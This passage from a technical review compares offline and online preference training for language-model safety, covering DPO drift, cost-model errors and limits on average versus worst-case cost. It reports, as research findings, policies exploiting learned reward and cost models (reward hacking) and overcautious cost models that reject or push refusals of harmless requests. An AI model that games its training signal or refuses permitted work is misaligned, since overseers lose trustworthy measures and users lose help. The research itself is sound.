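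This failure is striking because refusing was the only goal of the training. Outdated data cannot fully explain it, since the pairs came from the starting models. The offline set-up removed the chance to correct the drift, because it collected no new samples that would have shown the models beginning to comply.

Razin and colleagues prevented the drop and raised refusal rates by choosing pairs whose two responses differ more. They scored each pair by how similar the model's internal representations of its responses were, and kept the least similar 5%. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate again. Adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the preferred response prevented the drop too, but raised refusal rates less. The constrained methods that use a DPO loss could fail in the same way, although their measured safety rates suggest that the problem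 was not severe in those experiments.

### Online and offline training on the same preferences

The most careful study of the gap between online and offline training, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), is now two years old and used small models. Tang, Guo and colleagues took response pairs from four public datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, general chat and harmlessness, and relabelled them with an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model that stood in for human judgement.

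The offline and online runs both used IPO, a method related to DPO that targets a fixed gap between the two log ratios. The offline runs trained a policy with 770 million parameters directly on the relabelled pairs. The online runs used the same pairs to train a preference model of that size, which then evaluated new responses from the policy. The online runs therefore used no additional information about the golden model's preferences, so it was not obvious that they would do better.

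The researchers compared the quality each method achieved at a given KL divergence from the starting model. They measured quality as the win rate against a strong fixed policy, with the golden model as judge. In both kinds of run, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. This is over-optimisation, where fitting an imperfect training signal more closely eventually makes the real result worse.

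Online training generally performed better than offline training at the same divergence, and its best results were higher on all four datasets. Its lead at peak performance was smaller for harmlessness and chat than for summarisation and helpfulness. The tuning favoured offline training, since Tang and colleagues pooled offline runs with many settings but used one set of settings for the online runs.

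They then tested five explanations.

| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more responses | Save the data from an online run, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on chat |
| The stored responses are poor | Train offline on responses from the final online policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| Offline policies are worse judges of pairs | Compare judging accuracy with win rate | Almost no correlation |
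| The loss contrasts two responses | Imitate only the preferred response | The gap remains, except on chat |
| The policies are too small | Repeat with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrows slowly |

In the first test, offline training on the saved data in their original order repeats the online run step by step. Shuffling the data keeps every response but breaks the match between each batch and the policy that generated it. A little shuffling did no harm, but a lot made the results much worse. Better responses did not make up for losing this match. Offline training went better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model.

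I would not write off coverage, however.

Training on the shuffled data matched online training when the loss only imitated the preferred response. With IPO, it came closer to online training on two of three tasks as the policies grew. Current models have far more than 11 billion parameters, so coverage may explain more of the gap between offline and online training today than it did in 2024.

Coverage also matters in theory. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, any offline method that samples only from the starting model needs a number of pairs proportional to C/ε², where ε is the acceptable error and C measures how poorly the starting model covers the good responses. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as many pairs. In on-policy training, each round's samples improve coverage for the next,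 so the method converges much faster if each batch is large enough.

### Newer explanations of the gap

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) examine the third explanation in the table. Iterated DPO trains a separate preference model to label new responses, whereas offline DPO uses the policy itself as the preference model. Zhang et al. found that the separate model estimated preferences more accurately than the policy when both started from the same network and data. The separate model was also more robust to bad data because, unlike the policy, it could not memorise randomly flipped labels.

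Zhang and colleagues' method, DP3O, stays offline but uses the separate model's probabilities as labels. If that model gives a response a 70% chance of being preferred, the policy can train on that probability instead of treating the preference as certain. In a controlled test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the average win rate was 63.3% for DPO, 68.0% for DP3O and 72.7% for iterated DPO. DP3O therefore closed about half of the gap between DPO and iterated DPO, though Zhang and colleagues call it comparable to the iterated method. The other half presumably comes from the new responses used in iterated DPO.

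*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a different account, which concerns the KL penalty. It splits the DPO loss into a term that favours a larger gap between the log ratios and a term that penalises the square of that gap. On the model's own responses, reducing the squared term has the same effect as reducing the KL divergence. On stored responses, this is true only while the model is close to the reference model. Further away, the squared term can lower the probability of both responses in a stored pair and shift it to text outside the dataset.

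Their correction multiplies each pair's loss by a weight:

w = (π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) × (π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))

The method uses importance sampling, which reweights old samples to approximate new ones. A cap on the weight, w, stops a few pairs from dominating. The best cap in the paper's tests was about 2.7. The printed formula takes the larger of w and the cap, but the text describes the cap as a maximum, so the formula should take the smaller.

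At the start of training, w = 1. For Policy 2 in the refusal example, w is 0.44 × 0.0044, or about 0.002, so the pair has almost no further effect. The correction works much like stopping training early. It cannot reverse a shift to the unsafe answer, because the stored responses include no example of that answer to reweight.

Early stopping is still useful. On a summarisation task with weak regularisation (β = 0.01), most other methods peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse, but the corrected version did not. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, GPT-4 chose the corrected version's responses over the dataset's preferred ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. This score does not separate harm from helpfulness.

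Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, question whether DPO and RLHF have the same goal at all. They argue that the two agree only if the reference model is good enough, meaning that for every pair:

log(π_ref(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) > −(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) / β

Suppose the reference model writes the worse response 100 times as often as the better one, the reward gap is 0.3 and β = 0.1. The left side is −4.6 and the right side is −3, so the condition fails. The best RLHF policy would still write the worse response about five times as often as the better one.

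If annotators choose the better response 57% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for a reward gap of 0.3, the two methods have the same optimal policy. The claim that a poor reference model gives them different goals therefore seems too strong. Their optimal policies do differ when each pair has only one label, because the DPO loss then keeps falling as the gap widens, but this can happen with a good reference model too. DPO rewards improvement relative to the reference model, so its loss can fall steadily while an unsafe response remains the more likely of the two.

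### A comparison that measured safety

Xu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on harm. They trained Llama-2-7B on the Safe RLHF data after merging its helpfulness and safety rankings into one. If both responses were safe, the more helpful one ranked higher. Otherwise, the safer one did. They then scored the results with the cost model released with Safe RLHF. Helpfulness is measured relative to the released Safe RLHF model, and each of the three rows after plain DPO adds a step to the row above it.

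| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| First fine-tune on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Also drop pairs with two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Also drop pairs with two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterated DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterated DPO, round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| Iterated DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
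| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Careful selection of the stored pairs greatly reduced the share of unsafe responses, but 4.2% of the best offline model's responses were still unsafe, against 0.1% after four iterated rounds. The last filter also removed the pairs with two safe responses. Those were the only pairs whose labels reflected helpfulness, so the model could learn only safety from the rest.

Iterated DPO matched PPO on safety but was much less helpful, so fresh responses alone do not explain PPO's result. The experiment shows that sampling can make a model safer, but it had no cost limit or multiplier, so it doesn't test whether sampling helps a model stay within a chosen τ. The more recent comparisons by Zhang and colleagues and by Lanchantin and colleagues measure general quality or mathematics and don't measure harm separately.

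### Underestimated costs outside language

Researchers in robotics and control have worked on offline training with cost limits for longer. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) gives the usual statement of the problem, which has two limits:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ τ and D(π ‖ π_data) ≤ d

J_r and J_c are the expected total reward and cost, π_data is the policy that collected the data, and D measures the distance between π_data and the new policy. The second limit is there because nobody can check J_c by running the new policy.

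Instead, these methods learn a cost critic, a network that predicts the total future cost of an action. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that whenever λ is above zero, training favours actions with a low predicted cost, which tend to be ones whose cost the critic has underestimated. Suppose ten untried actions all have a true cost of 5, and the predictions have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest prediction will be about 1.9 on average. A policy that chose that action would appear to meet a cost limit of 2, although its true cost would be 5.

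In tasks with many steps, the error then spreads, because the critic learns the cost of earlier actions partly from its own predictions for later ones. Reward predictions have similar errors, but *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that these errors matter less. A reward critic only has to rank the actions correctly, whereas a cost critic has to predict the size of the cost accurately.

One remedy is to estimate costs pessimistically. *Don't Trade Off Safety* trains several cost critics and takes as its estimate their average prediction plus a multiple of their standard deviation. If three critics predict costs of 1, 2 and 6, the average is 3 and the standard deviation is about 2.2, so with a multiple of 1 the method assumes a cost of 5.2. The critics tend to agree on actions that the data cover well, so the method adds less to the estimates for those actions.

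Another version, CPQ, needs only one critic. *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024) describes how it adds a term to the critic's loss that raises the predicted cost of actions unlike those in the data. The ordinary loss keeps the predictions for familiar actions close to the recorded costs. The cost limit then steers the policy away from unfamiliar actions as well as harmful ones. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) also lowers the predicted rewards of unfamiliar actions. Any kind of pessimism rules out some safe actions.

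The alternative is to stay within the data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) trains its safety critic without evaluating actions that are missing from the data. However, the separate policy that rescues the robot from danger may consider such actions. In some states every recorded action is unsafe, so an unknown action that might be safe is better than a known unsafe one. The same reasoning applies to prompts for which both stored responses are harmful.

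A dataset may also contain no violations, because the people who collected it were careful. A model trained on it then has no high-cost examples to learn from. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) addresses this case by supplying a description of the constraint alongside the safe data.

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) presents PreSa, a method that does not predict costs. It learns from preference pairs and from labels that mark stretches of behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its multiplier enforces a minimum average probability of classifying the stored stretches correctly. A developer can check this constraint on the dataset, which makes fully offline training possible, but the constraint does not limit the new policy's cost. Tang and colleagues found that a language model's accuracy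 at judging responses is a poor guide to the responses it generates, so meeting the constraint may not make the model's outputs safe. In simulated control tasks, however, PreSa learned safe policies about as often as, or more often than, methods with access to the true costs.

The correction is much simpler with live data. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) compares the critic's average prediction with the average cost of recent episodes and shifts the predictions by the difference. If the critic predicts 20 on average and the episodes average 30, the method adds 10 to each prediction. The shift is approximate because the two averages cover different states. An offline method can't make this correction because it has no recent episodes to compare with.

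For a chat model, the cost model scores whole responses, so errors do not spread from one step to the next. The selection effect remains, since the policy can still drift towards responses that the cost model scores too low.

### The case for a fixed dataset

Offline training takes less time. In Zhang and colleagues' controlled test, DPO took 0.92 hours, DP3O 1.55 and iterated DPO 2.67. The saving should be larger for agents, because each sample may involve a long series of searches and tool calls. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains a research agent offline for this reason. The starting model attempts each task several times, and the two best and two worst attempts form up to four pairs per task, for a total of about 21,000 pairs. All the sampling happens before DPO begins.

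Offline training can also be easier to get right. When Xu and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter model to write code with a basic version of PPO, its success rate on introductory problems fell from 38.6% to 18.0%. They needed normalised advantages, larger batches and a slowly updated reference model to raise it to 44.4%. But offline training can fail too. On a harder set of programming contest problems, DPO reduced the success rate from 15.2% to zero and the model wrote meaningless code, while the tuned PPO reached 22.4%.

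A fixed dataset makes experiments easier to repeat because two methods can learn from exactly the same responses. An auditor can also read those responses before training. None of these studies measured how much more repeatable the results are, and small numerical differences remain between runs on the same hardware.

The strongest argument for offline training in robotics is that it involves no dangerous exploration. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li and Kooij, 2026) describes how methods that explore without regard to cost violate limits while they collect data. Avoiding such exploration matters less for a chat model than for an agent whose actions during training can affect real files, accounts or people.

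### Sampling from time to time

Much of the benefit of online training seems to survive when the model samples only occasionally. Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied s, the number of training steps between updates of the model copy that writes the responses. They measured win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions with GPT-4 as judge, and accuracy on 500 maths problems.

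| Training | AlpacaEval | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| DPO, s = 100 | – | 58.9% |
| DPO, s = 10 | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| DPO, s = 5 | 78.7% | – |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 83.1% | 58.7% |

Moving from offline training to s = 10 raised the AlpacaEval score by 28 points, and moving from there to fully online training added only 1.5. In maths, sampling from a copy of the model up to 100 steps old worked as well as sampling from the current one. Larger values of s also make training more efficient, because many machines can write responses in parallel without waiting for each update.

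In constrained training, each refresh would also be a chance to measure the average cost and adjust λ. At s = 10, the measurement would never be more than ten steps old. Lanchantin and colleagues did not train with a cost limit, so this is untested.

Training in full rounds is a slower version of the same idea. In Zhang and colleagues' test, iterated DPO scored 41.2% after the first round, 61.8% after the second and 72.7% after the third, overtaking offline DPO (63.3%) only in the last round. Each round used a third of the prompts, which partly explains the slow start.

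Iteration also depends heavily on the model that labels the new responses. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the original preference labels, offline DPO won 37.6% of comparisons. Iterated DPO won 19.3% after one round and 11.3% after three, because each round trained the policy on more of the preference model's mistakes. With 30% of the labels flipped, iteration still helped, winning 54.4% of comparisons against 49.1% for offline DPO. A developer with unreliable harm labels may therefore be safer with a fixed dataset, and one who does iterate should at least check the labels between rounds.

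Mixed schemes add new responses to the old data instead of replacing it. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (2025) combines fresh samples with half of a fixed preference dataset in each of three rounds, although its experiment does not isolate the effect of mixing. A good reason to keep some stored data is that, as Zhao and colleagues note, online preference training can only compare responses that the model writes. If the model never refuses a certain kind of dangerous request, a stored pair can supply the refusal.

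## Errors in the learned cost model

A stored refusal or a fresh sample helps only if the cost model scores it correctly. Every method above limits that score, which is an estimate of harm. Write c* for the cost that a perfectly accurate model would give. Then:

E[c*] = E[c] + E[c* − c]

Training keeps the average predicted cost, E[c], at or below τ, but it does not limit E[c* − c], the average amount by which the cost model underestimates harm. This average error can grow during training even if it was zero on the test data, because training changes which responses the policy produces.

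### Where the score's zero lies

Preference pairs alone don't determine a cost model's zero point, because adding an amount a(x) to the cost of every response to prompt x changes no preference. This is a problem for cost limits, which rely on the model's raw scores. For the same reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it produces, not by its raw scores.

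The added amounts a(x) raise the measured average cost by E[a(x)]. Because λ depends on that average, the effect is the same as training with a limit of τ − E[a(x)], whose value is unknown.

This hidden limit also moves when the mix of prompts changes. Suppose an accurate model would give a policy an average cost of −1 on both medical and coding prompts. A model fitted only to pairs could add 3 to the medical costs and subtract 3 from the coding costs, giving averages of 2 and −4. With equal numbers of each prompt, the overall average is still −1. If 80% of the prompts are medical, the overall average rises to 0.8, which exceeds a limit of 0 even though the policy hasn't changed.

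Safe RLHF uses safety labels to keep the cost model's zero point near the border between safe and unsafe responses. If a prompt has a safe response with a cost of −2 and an unsafe one with a cost of 2, the two label terms in the loss add up to 0.25. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the ranking term unchanged but raises the label terms to 1.32, because the safe response now has a positive cost. The labels constrain the zero point less on a prompt whose stored responses are all safe, because they then only push costs down.

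One threshold is enough here because the Bradley-Terry model fixes the scale of the scores. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also estimates how much opinions about a response vary, so it needs labels against two thresholds to determine both the level and the spread.

Chittepu and colleagues drop the label terms in HC-RLHF, a version of Safe RLHF that tests the trained model before accepting it, because they argue that these terms artificially raise the costs of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones. Yet they still count a response as harmful if its cost is above 0, and they try limits from 0 down to −12. For a given cost model, −12 is stricter than 0, but neither limit corresponds to a known level of harm. Pairwise training gives no gradient to a constant in the output layer, so the zero point depends partly on the network's starting values.

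Comparisons between two policies on the same prompts, such as MoCAN's margin, remain meaningful, but counts of harmful responses are much less reliable. A developer could partly correct the counts by labelling a sample of responses and finding the cost score at which people judge half of them unsafe, though this would correct only the average and not the differences between prompts.

### How accurate the Safe RLHF cost models were

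On held-out pairs, the cost models from the three rounds of Safe RLHF picked the response that annotators had judged more harmful 74.47%, 76.07% and 74.17% of the time. The annotators, hired by Dai and colleagues, agreed with each other on only about two-thirds of safety rankings. If the annotators are interchangeable, even a perfect cost model could match only about 79% of their choices, so these models had little room to improve.

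Accuracy at classifying single responses matters more for the limit, because those labels set the zero point. It was 95.62% in the first round, 84.54% in the second and 85.88% in the third, so the error rate more than tripled after round one. The researchers added their attack prompts, or red-team prompts, to the data in round two, and these are an obvious possible cause. But the responses also came from a newer policy and the mix of other prompts changed, and the paper does not isolate the cause.

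The cost model's 14% error rate is large compared with the final model's 2.45% rate of harmful responses. If the cost model made errors equally often on safe and unsafe responses, it would flag about 16% of the final model's responses, most of them wrongly, and miss one in seven of the harmful ones. The published accuracy does not separate false alarms from misses, although only misses let harmful responses past the limit.

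### Ranking two harmless answers

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the ranking term can override the safety labels. When annotators compare two harmless answers, they must rank one as worse, and the ranking term then raises that answer's cost.

Their example has two safe responses, with the safer one fixed at a cost of −0.9. They assume that K responses bring K labels but N = K(K − 1)/2 comparisons. The cost of the other safe response, c₂, settles where the two pressures balance:

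K σ(c₂) = N (1 − σ(c₂ + 0.9))

With 5 responses there are 10 comparisons, and c₂ is about 0.1. The cost model would therefore treat the response as unsafe even though it is labelled safe.

The example is less convincing than it looks. Safe RLHF's loss has a label term for both responses in every pair, so the number of label terms grows with the number of comparisons. With one label term per comparison, c₂ settles at −0.45, which is safe. The example also holds the first cost fixed. If both costs can vary, values of −10 and −5 fit the ranking and both labels almost perfectly. A second example in the paper reports a loss of 12.2 for a correctly ordered pair, but it reverses Safe RLHF's convention for which response is more harmful. Under Safe RLHF's convention, the loss is 0.44.

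The evidence from real responses is stronger. In one case, a novelist asked how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the reply said this was impossible without a lockpick and suggested a locksmith. The Safe RLHF cost model scored this reply 0.80 and classified it as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues think the model responds more to words such as "dangerous" and "unethical" than to meaning.

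Their own method, CS-RLHF, uses a classifier trained without rankings. They fine-tuned the last six layers of Llama-2-7B-chat on 2,500 prompts and responses, each labelled safe or unsafe. Some of the safe examples deliberately contained alarming words. Any response that could help someone do harm counted as unsafe, whatever the user's intent. The classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1.

The researchers then ran 1,000 prompts through both trained policies, scored the responses with both cost models, and had experts check the responses each cost model accepted as safe.

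| Policy | Cost model | Accepted as safe | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 786 | 714 | 72 |
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 898 | 842 | 56 |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 | 13 |

When either cost model accepted a response, experts agreed 91–94% of the time. The CS-RLHF cost model accepted far more responses at that level of agreement, so it seems much better at recognising safe ones. But it also accepted more harmful responses in total, 72 compared with 8 for the first policy, which matters if the aim is to limit harm.

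The Safe RLHF cost model performed so poorly that the comparison needs some caution. At least 714 of the first policy's responses were safe, but this cost model accepted only 86 of them. It classified at most about 36% of the 1,000 responses correctly, compared with about 85% in Dai and colleagues' later rounds. It may fail on unfamiliar prompts, but a wrong threshold or prompt format could also explain a drop this large.

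Results were similar on XSTest, the benchmark for excessive refusals. People judged 400 of the Safe RLHF policy's 450 responses correct. The CS-RLHF cost model classified 412 as correct, while the Safe RLHF cost model classified only 32 as correct.

A classifier makes the limit easier to interpret because, if its scores are well calibrated, τ = 0.05 means an average 5% chance that a response is unsafe. In Safe RLHF, however, a classifier's raw output worked less well than the combined loss. CS-RLHF also replaced the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty, so the results of its policy do not show which cost model is better for training. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that 2,500 examples cannot cover every kind of harm and that a yes-or-no label ignores severity.

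### Why training finds the underestimated responses

Training favours responses with underestimated costs, as it does with robots' cost critics, and a simple case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that, among the reference model's responses to a prompt, the true cost is normally distributed with variance V. The cost model adds an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and variance v, and reward is unrelated to either. The best policy for a given λ then lowers the two averages by different amounts:

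fall in measured cost = λ(V + v)/β

fall in true cost = λV/β

Only a fraction V/(V + v) of the measured reduction in cost is real. If the reference model's average cost is 5, with V = 4 and v = 1, training to a measured cost limit of 0 leaves a true average cost of 1. The rest of the measured reduction comes from choosing responses whose cost the cost model underestimates. Raising λ lowers both the measured and true average costs but widens the gap between them.

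In practice, the cost model's errors are rarely independent of reward, which can make their effects worse. The most helpful response to a dangerous prompt is often harmful, and training favours it if the cost model misses the harm. When the cost model overestimates the cost of safe responses, the policy learns to avoid them and may stop producing them, so new samples no longer expose the error.

### Exploitation in experiments with learned rewards

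Most language-model experiments on this problem use rewards without a cost model. A large "gold" model usually stands in for human judges, as in the comparison of online and offline training. It labels pairs of responses, a smaller proxy model learns from those labels, and the policy trains on the proxy's score. Researchers can then measure how far the proxy and gold scores diverge.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this set-up with Alpaca-7B as the policy and proxies of up to 2.7 billion parameters. It classed a response as unsupported if it contained a token that was effectively impossible at that point given the proxy's training data. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of comparisons involving supported responses but only 58.10% of those involving unsupported ones. As training went on,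 the policy produced more unsupported responses, on which the proxy was less reliable.

One baseline, constrained PPO, caps the proxy reward at a level chosen to prevent over-optimisation. It kept the proxy score near the cap, but the gold score kept changing. A cost limit could fail in the same way, with the measured cost steady at τ while the true cost rises.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the proxy's accuracy fell towards 50%, the level of random guessing, as the policy moved away from its starting point. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model without a special remedy reduced its win rate against reference answers from 37.8% to 26.9%.

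### Ensembles, support and pessimism

Robotics researchers use ensembles to estimate costs pessimistically. Ensembles can also make reward estimates pessimistic by penalising responses on which the reward models disagree. This fails when every model makes the same mistake, which is likely if they all learned from the same data.

Another remedy is to keep the policy on familiar text. Dai, Chen and colleagues propose BSPO, which gives any unsupported token the lowest possible value and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged. A KL penalty instead discourages all movement away from the reference model, even towards responses that the proxy can score accurately. In their experiments, BSPO reached the highest gold score with all three sizes of proxy, while training with an ensemble of four models still led to over-optimisation.

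Ono and colleagues instead examine each response's advantage, A, which is its reward minus the average for its group. They calculate how far the weights of the reward model's output layer would have to move before A changed sign:

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

Here h is the vector that the output layer receives for the response, and h̄ is the group's average vector. SignCert-PO multiplies each response's advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the amount of caution. With ε = 0.1 and a distance of 2 between h and h̄, an advantage of 0.5 gives Δ = 0.25 and a weight of 0.6. An advantage of 0.1 gives Δ = 0.05 and a weight of −1, which reverses the direction of the update.

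The table gives win rates against human-written answers, judged by the gold model. AdvPO, another baseline, estimates the uncertainty of a single reward model and trains the policy on a pessimistic version of that model's score.

| Training | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.7% | 27.3% | 35.6% | 37.8% |
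| No special remedy | 21.0% | 66.9% | 89.9% | 26.9% |
| Ensemble | 6.1% | 59.6% | 81.8% | 38.3% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 63.1% | 31.3% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% |

No remedy helped in every setting. BSPO was the best method for one summarisation model and the worst for another. The ensemble made all the summarisation results worse, but its members were smaller than the single reward models used elsewhere. Some of the results also come from only one run. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by its gold win rate. A developer without a gold model could not do this, so results in practice would probably be worse. With a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), the gold score collapsed even with SignCert-PO.

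A reward model can also learn pessimism directly. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) presents PET, a method in which the current reward model picks the best of several sampled responses. Training then lowers the scores of the picked responses relative to ordinary ones, while still requiring the model to predict the recorded preferences. This should reduce overestimated scores while preserving those the data support. On a summarisation task, picking responses with the adjusted model raised the win rate against human summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%, with no KL penalty. A cost version would raise the cost scores of responses that look unusually harmless, but the paper tested only rewards.

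### Refitting the score between rounds

The most direct remedy is to label the policy's new responses and retrain the score model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of this with a 410-million-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and preferences on 1,000 instructions per round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point, but by the fourth it stayed positive at the same distance. A small amount of over-optimisation remained with every design they tested, and most designs gained little after the third round.

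Training the reward model on the pooled data from every round worked best. Using only the newest data or averaging the reward models from different rounds took less compute but was less effective. Restarting the policy from the original supervised model each time also helped. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, even with a better reward model. A developer who finds that a policy has exploited the cost model may therefore need to discard the policy as well as refit the cost model.

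BSPO, SignCert-PO, PET and the refitting experiment tested only rewards. The remedies should in principle apply to costs too, but the trade-off is different because a pessimistic cost model can make a policy refuse harmless requests.

The direct tests on costs come from control tasks. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the largest prediction from four cost critics, which makes underestimates less likely where the critics disagree. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) first trains a cost model on stored pairs and safety labels. As the policy changes, it collects new labels and adjusts the cost model until its predicted rate of violations matches the rate in the labels.

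A similar check on a chat model would need few labels. If 6% of a policy's responses were unsafe, 400 fresh labels would usually be enough to estimate that rate to within about 2.3 percentage points. This would show that a cost model's estimate of 1% was too low, but would not identify which harmful responses the model had missed.

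## Limiting the average cost or limiting the worst outputs

Even with a perfectly accurate cost model, a limit on average cost can allow rare severe harm. If 99 responses each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies E[c] ≤ 0. Many constrained methods for language models use this kind of limit, including the LARA method of Chittepu and colleagues. A confidence bound on the average, as in HC-RLHF, protects against an unlucky sample but not against severe harm that is rare enough to keep the average within the limit.

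What counts as worse depends on which alternative is used. The table compares the batch above with a second batch, where 90 responses have a cost of −1 and 10 have a cost of +5.

| Measure | One response at +50 | Ten responses at +5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | −0.49 | −0.40 |
| Average of max(c, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 9.2 | 5 |
| Share of responses above 0 | 1% | 10% |

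One batch contains one very harmful response, and the other contains ten milder ones. Both meet the limit on average cost when τ = 0, and their averages are equal if negative costs are counted as zero. The average of the worst 5% is higher for the first batch, while the share of responses with a cost above zero is higher for the second. A developer therefore has to decide whether rare severe harm or frequent mild harm matters more before choosing what to limit.

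### Stopping safe answers from offsetting unsafe ones

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the problem "safety compensation". Their method, RePO, counts every negative cost as zero:

maximise E[r] − λE[max(c, 0)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The penalty disappears only when every response is safe. A refusal with a cost of −10 lowers the penalty no more than one with a cost of −1, so it cannot offset a harmful answer elsewhere.

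In practice, RePO splits each batch in two. Safe responses train the policy for reward alone, while unsafe ones use the combined advantage from Safe RLHF. The penalty weight then changes by this rule:

λ_new = min(λ_old + α × average of max(c, 0), λ_max)

This λ can only rise. A language model always gives unsafe responses some probability, so with enough training λ should reach its cap, λ_max, and RePO then becomes a fixed penalty. Peng and colleagues prove that the uncapped version is equivalent to requiring c ≤ 0 for every response. RePO can realistically make violations fewer and milder, but someone still has to choose λ_max.

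The table gives their main results, scored with the reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF.

| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% |
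| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% |

A model can have a low average cost and still produce unsafe responses. The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca had an average cost of −12.5, but more than 9% of its responses were unsafe. RePO reduced that share to about 4% and achieved a higher reward.

Peng and colleagues treat their comparison of RePO with Safe RLHF as a test of rectification alone, but it does not seem to isolate that effect. On Alpaca, they compared RePO with models that other researchers had already trained and released. RePO also had the lower average cost on both starting models, so a stricter τ might have given Safe RLHF some of the same benefit. Peng and colleagues scored the results with the same cost model that guided RePO's training. On mostly different prompts, GPT-4 rated only 72.0% of the RePO Alpaca model's responses safe, though this was still well above Safe RLHF's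 51.2%.

In a more convincing experiment, they started from a model whose average cost was already within the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with a limit on the average cost made the model no safer, while training with rectified costs reduced the number of unsafe responses.

These results show no loss of helpfulness, but they don't include refusals of harmless prompts, which are the problem a strict limit is most likely to cause. SafeDPO, which also aims to make every response safe, refused more harmless prompts than Safe RLHF.

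### A fixed penalty on the average

CS-RLHF, the method with the classifier as its cost model, uses a similar-looking objective:

maximise E[r] − λ max(E[c] − τ, 0)

RePO sets negative costs to zero before averaging, whereas CS-RLHF averages first, and this makes a large difference to the penalty. For the batch with one response at +50 and τ = 0, RePO's penalty is 0.5λ and CS-RLHF's is zero. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their objective enforces safety only in expectation, so safe answers can still offset unsafe ones.

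Because their classifier's scores lie between 0 and 1, limiting the average also limits how many responses can score high. With τ = 0.05, at most 10% of responses could score 0.5 or more, since a larger share would push the average above 0.05 even if every other response scored 0.

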